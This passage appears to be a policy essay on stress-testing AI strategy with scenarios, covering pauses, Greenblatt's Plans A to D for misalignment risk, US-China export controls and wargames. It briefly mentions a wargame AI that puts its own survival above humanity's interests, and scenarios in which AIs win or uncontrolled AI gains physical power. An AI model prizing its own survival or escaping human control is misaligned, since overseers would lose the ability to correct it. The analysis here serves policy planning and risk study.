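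The tester then checks the promise against scenarios that differ on those conditions. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese rival is two months behind, so a six-month pause gives it the lead. In the fast branch of the story Dean posted under the name romeo, two other American companies automate coding two months after the leader, so the pause fails there too. In the slow branch, China is ahead by late 2034, and an American company that paused would fall further behind.

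The AI Futures Project suggests asking at each point in the story what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. In equilibrium, everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. A rival that hears about the pause, for example, has an obvious reason to speed up. One reader of the proposal objects that leaders such as Trump often act on ego or whim. That is a good reason to run the story twice, once with a rival who acts sensibly and once with one who doesn't.

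The tester can then revise the plan to fix the weak step. Congress could require all American companies to pause together, so that only China's progress would matter. The pause would then be safe only if China were more than six months behind. The company could also treat a lead of less than six months over its nearest rival as a warning sign that it can no longer keep its promise safely and should look for another plan.

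The AI Futures Project found a weak step in its own plan this way. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but while writing the story, they realized that much of the technology for checking such a deal didn't exist. Earlier in the story, they added a crash program to develop it, and they gave that work a higher priority in real life.

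This method tests grand plans most severely. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause wouldn't stop the race in *AI 2027*, but it might still do some good. For modest proposals like this, the AI Futures Project suggests finding a scenario in which the proposal makes a difference, then asking how much the writer had to change the most likely scenario to produce it.

### Plans A to D

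A company that pauses alone is following what AI safety researchers call Plan C. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they need and how much time they gain for safety work.

| Plan | Who slows down | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, by agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The United States, while it hinders China to protect its lead | 1 to 3 years |
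| C | The leading company, which spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody, though a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power | Little or none |

Nobody can simply choose one of these plans. A safety researcher who prefers Plan A may work at a company in a Plan D world. The list still helps researchers decide what to work on. A safety method that takes two years to develop might be ready in time under Plan A or B, but it would not help under Plan C, where the company has to hand the research over to AIs quickly, even if its methods are crude.

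Dean asks scenario writers to say which plan applies once AI has automated coding, who makes the decisions, who is ahead, and how much goes into making AI safer rather than more capable. In his fast branch, which is Plan C, the leading company waits only two months before its most dangerous training run because it fears its rivals are catching up. Two months is the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

The slow branch is Plan B with the countries reversed, since China hinders its rival and gains time. China is only four months ahead when it trains its superintelligence, much less than Greenblatt's one to three years.

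A slower timeline makes Plan A easier because engineers have longer to develop inspection equipment. It makes Plan B harder for the United States, which can't hinder China much by withholding chips and machines that China has learned to make.

### Giving the rivals to other players

Whoever writes a scenario decides what everyone does, so it is easy to make a rival cooperate just when the plan depends on it. A wargame avoids this by giving each role to a different person. The AI Futures Project runs games in which players pursue the interests of their own roles, which helps keep the story close to equilibrium.

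In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved as fast as it does in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined its values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

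Games can also show how much a strategy depends on who adopts it. In one game, an unusually careful and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, only China was unusually careful and competent, and the AIs won easily. China wanted a pause but had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't want to slow down.

Two games are very weak evidence, especially when the AI's goals depend partly on luck. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had no time to build up its chip industry. A slower scenario would give it that time. It would be worth playing the same game from 2030, once with China still dependent on foreign chipmaking machines and once with China able to make its own. If China got a deal only in the second version, that would suggest its bargaining power depends on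 chips.

The same mistakes could recur even across many games. A facilitator has to decide quickly whether a cyberattack works or how much a new algorithm helps, and the results partly reflect those guesses. Adler also points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so a real one would probably have made better plans than his.

### Choosing which worlds to test

A test can reveal only the failures that could occur in its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose its scenarios more systematically than Dean did. It began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. These included whether AI automates AI research, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement.

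CFG treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations. It then removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or unimportant, and grouped the rest by similarity. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, with two endings each.

Filtering is necessary, but it can remove important scenarios. Each time CFG rules out a pair of answers, it discards a quarter of the 512 combinations. Under one of its rules, without an international agreement, no developer can be a year ahead of everyone else while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. This rule is correct if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else, both conditions would be met, so the rule also excludes a clear Chinese lead.

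CFG's nine factors don't include whether China can make its own advanced chips. A strategy that works only while China depends on foreign machines could therefore pass CFG's test without anyone noticing its main weakness. CFG got advice from 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, and used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit, so any agreement between its scenarios and *AI 2027* is not fully independent evidence.

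Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the American government, use only three questions to define eight possible worlds. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, also available as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best AI.

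Sullivan and Feldman want the American government to choose the world it thinks most likely and test each policy against it first. They want it to prepare next for the most dangerous worlds, even if they are less likely. Officials would look for policies that work in several worlds and note which policies they could reverse and which would do damage if their main guess was wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds had changed.

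The eight worlds have no dates, which is a problem for slower timelines. Catching up with American chips is hard now, but it could be much easier in 2040. If AI took until then to automate coding, the United States could begin in a world where export controls work and end in one where they don't. Giving each world a start and end date would fix this.

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 are less useful as a test. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models, and American AI is one to two years ahead. In the other, the United States does nothing, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI around the world.

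The two futures differ mainly in whether the government follows Anthropic's advice. Testing that advice would require at least two more. In one, the United States would tighten its controls and China would catch up anyway. In the other, the United States would do nothing and China would still fall behind because it couldn't make enough memory. Anthropic wrote the futures to explain its recommendations, and they do that well, but they can't show whether the recommendations would work.

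Scenario writers can also ask other people what would happen in each world. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts about four worlds.

### An illustration with four strategies and four worlds

The example below is an illustration of the method, and its entries are rough judgments. It looks at four things the American government could do:

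- restrict sales of chipmaking machines, parts and repairs to China more tightly
- negotiate a deal with China to slow AI down, with inspections
- build more power plants and robots at home
- pay people who lose work or income to AI

In the first scenario, superintelligence arrives within months of automated coding, while China is still far behind on chips. In the next two, takeoff lasts a few years, and China catches up on chips by the early 2030s in one and not until around 2040 in the other. In the fourth, AI stops improving well short of superintelligence.

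| Strategy | Fast takeoff before catch-up | Slow takeoff, catch-up by the early 2030s | Slow takeoff, catch-up near 2040 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on chipmaking tools | Add little to an existing lead | Could delay catch-up or help cause it | Probably help most | Some benefit, with high costs |
| A deal with inspections | Works only if already in force | More appealing to Washington, harder to check | Easier to check, less appealing to Washington | Little need for it yet |
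| More energy and robots | Help only if already built | Help most, but don't replace chips | Help America use its chips | Useful if other buyers want them |
| Income support | Needs to be law beforehand | Badly needed for several years | Needed for even longer | Small payments are enough |

**Tighter controls.** In the fast scenario, the United States already has far more chips, and new limits on machines would take years to make much difference. Even with controls, it would still need a plan for using its lead. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what America would do in the year or so before China caught up. It could hack Chinese projects, sell China access or simply enjoy the economic growth, which are very different strategies.

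If China is on course to catch up by the early 2030s, export controls could matter a great deal, as long as it still needs foreign parts and repairs. Once it has its own complete supply chain, Sullivan and Feldman think controls on chips would be "essentially useless". If China catches up only around 2040, controls could help preserve the American lead throughout a takeoff in the 2030s. In a plateau, a lead in computing power matters less. In CFG's version, good models shrink until they run on phones. Under controls, foreign toolmakers would still lose Chinese customers, and Beijing could still hold back minerals.

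A deal between the United States and China would need inspectors at work before a fast takeoff began, because the takeoff would leave no time to negotiate. If China catches up early, Washington has more reason to sign because it is losing its lead. But inspectors could no longer count Chinese chips from the records of a few foreign suppliers, and would need access to Chinese factories and toolmakers. If China catches up only around 2040, those records stay useful for longer, but American leaders may see no reason to give up their advantage. The best time for a deal may therefore be shortly before China becomes independent of foreign chip suppliers, when both countries can see that it soon will be.

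In a plateau, neither government has much reason to accept limits on AI. They could still develop inspection equipment and try it on a few data centers. If a cheaper training method later restarted progress, they would have a head start on inspections.

A program to expand electricity supply and robot production would come too late for a fast takeoff if it began when AI automated coding, because power plants take years to build. It would help most if China caught up early, because China's large lead in electricity and robots would then matter more. But it couldn't replace chips, and a large robot workforce would give an uncontrolled AI more physical power.

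If the United States keeps its lead in chips until about 2040, its electricity supply may limit how many chips it can use. If AI progress plateaus, factories and homes could use the electricity from new power plants, but a plant built beside a single data center might lose its only customer. Robots would be a good investment if they could do useful work with the AI available at the time.

In a fast takeoff, most people might keep their jobs until superintelligence arrived and then lose them faster than Congress could respond. Income support already written into law could start automatically, but it wouldn't help if people had lost control of the AI. In the two slow worlds, jobs disappear over several years, so support has to last longer and costs more. It might also make voters more patient with a deal that delayed the benefits of AI. In a plateau, a small wage insurance program might be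 enough.

No strategy in the table does well in every column. The government would be least likely to regret an automatic payment, but the payment would do almost nothing to keep AI under control. Export controls and a deal with China would do more, and the two could work together if the United States offered to relax the controls in return for inspections. China would value that offer most while it still needed foreign machines, which is another reason to prepare a deal early.

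### Do export controls buy time or speed China up?

Export controls leave China with fewer chips today, but they may also push it to replace foreign suppliers sooner. The net effect is disputed, and the entry for controls in a scenario where China catches up early depends on it.

Anthropic sees little evidence that China's efforts to build its own chip industry will threaten the American lead in computing. It notes that China's big chip programs began years before the export controls. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who wants more American chips and says importing them wouldn't slow the country's own efforts. If he is right, banning them shouldn't speed those efforts up much either. But he has an obvious interest in saying so, and Anthropic has an interest in the controls.

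Anthropic's point about timing shows that Beijing wanted independence before the controls, but not that Chinese chip factories wanted it too. The factories preferred ASML's machines while they could get them, so the controls may have brought Chinese toolmakers customers that state money alone couldn't.

Both effects can be real, and the timeline affects which one matters more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would need 15 years to build its own advanced machines if it could keep buying foreign ones, and that controls cut this to 12. For the first 12 years, China has less computing power because of the controls. For the next three, the United States can no longer threaten to cut China off, although without the controls it still could. The controls look like a good choice if superintelligence arrives in year 5, but the case for them is much weaker if it arrives in year 13.

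Controls could also lengthen the 15 years by denying Chinese engineers parts to use and machines to study, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. But China probably won't have its own 7 nm machines before the early 2030s, so if takeoff comes before then, controls look more likely to gain time than to lose it. If takeoff comes in the late 2030s, confidence in either outcome isn't justified.

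Researchers could learn more by comparing different kinds of equipment. If Chinese factories switched to domestic machines much faster for production steps that the controls cover than for similar steps that they don't, the controls probably caused some of the switch. It would also help to consider machines and chips separately, because selling China some AI chips while blocking the machines might weaken demand for Huawei's chips but would immediately give China more computing power.

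### Warning signs that come early enough

Once a test has shown where a strategy fails, planners can decide what would make them change it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction and review, recommends agreeing on such triggers in advance. Two of its examples are AI that can independently finish software projects lasting several weeks and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long timeline.

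A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. If inspection equipment takes two years to develop and a fast takeoff gives six months' notice, a government that waits for the warning won't have the equipment in time. It has to start development beforehand and use the warning to decide whether to install the equipment. Power plants may also take longer to build than the warning allows. New export controls can become law quickly, but machines already in Chinese factories may keep working for years.

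Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait to adjust jobs policy until they see effects in the labor market. Waiting makes sense for setting the size of a payment, but less for creating one, because Congress may take longer to pass a law than employers take to stop hiring. An automatic payment would avoid the delay.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts of how a decision would change the outcome. A forecast that China has a 20% chance of making EUV machines by a certain date, for example, doesn't show whether stricter controls would help. Two forecasts, one with stricter controls and one without, would be much more useful for judging the strategies in the table.

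### What scenarios can't show

A detailed scenario can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening.

But a strategy doesn't need the whole story to come true. If it depends on only three of the ten steps, and each still has an 80% chance, there is about a 51% chance that all three happen. This is why it's important to list a strategy's assumptions. Dean's household robots, for example, could arrive five years late without affecting an argument about inspections.

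Detail also makes a story feel more likely than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the forecasters gave it about three times the probability. The invasion made it easier to imagine how the break might happen.

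Writing more scenarios doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for countries they studied. As they considered more possibilities in detail, they raised the odds of many of them, until the total exceeded 100%. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters. The AI Futures Project knows that detail can create false confidence, and it wants to publish many different scenarios so that people don't fix on one. Tetlock's results suggest that readers might then take too many of them seriously.

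A simple precaution is to write down a probability for each world before and after the exercise, including one for "none of these", with each set adding up to 100%. If every world has become more likely, there is a mistake in the probabilities. CFG gives no probabilities because it wants policymakers to consider each scenario on its merits. That avoids false precision, but a government can't decide from the scenarios alone whether to spend more on preparing for a plateau or for a takeoff.

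Scenarios may also change the future they describe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how three ideas spread among American policymakers after ChatGPT came out: very capable AI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for a long time. Together, these ideas implied that the United States had to stop China from building it first. If Chinese leaders see Washington acting on that belief, they have more reason to race too.

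The two countries would compete over technology even without these stories, so it is hard to tell how much the stories matter. Scenarios can also discourage a race. *AI 2027* aimed to prevent the race it described, and *Plan A* gives governments an alternative to consider. Records of what officials read and what they decided afterwards would be better evidence of influence than an idea's popularity. Until such evidence exists, scenario writers could at least include a plausible scenario in which neither country races, as Sullivan and Feldman do.

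Dean and his colleagues have a good answer to critics who say that a scenario makes too many assumptions. Under the instructions for the workshop where Dean wrote his first scenario, authors imagine such a critic and ask for a change that would make the story more plausible without making it less specific. If the critic can't think of one, the author has done what the exercise asked; otherwise, the author has learned which step is weak.

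This answer justifies writing scenarios but not relying on just one, because even the best available scenario may have only a 1% chance of coming true. But someone who says only that America should "win the race" makes just as many assumptions and leaves most of them unstated. Dean, by contrast, wrote that China would have its own 7 nm machines in 2027, so anyone can compare that date with ASML's history, which suggests the 2030s.
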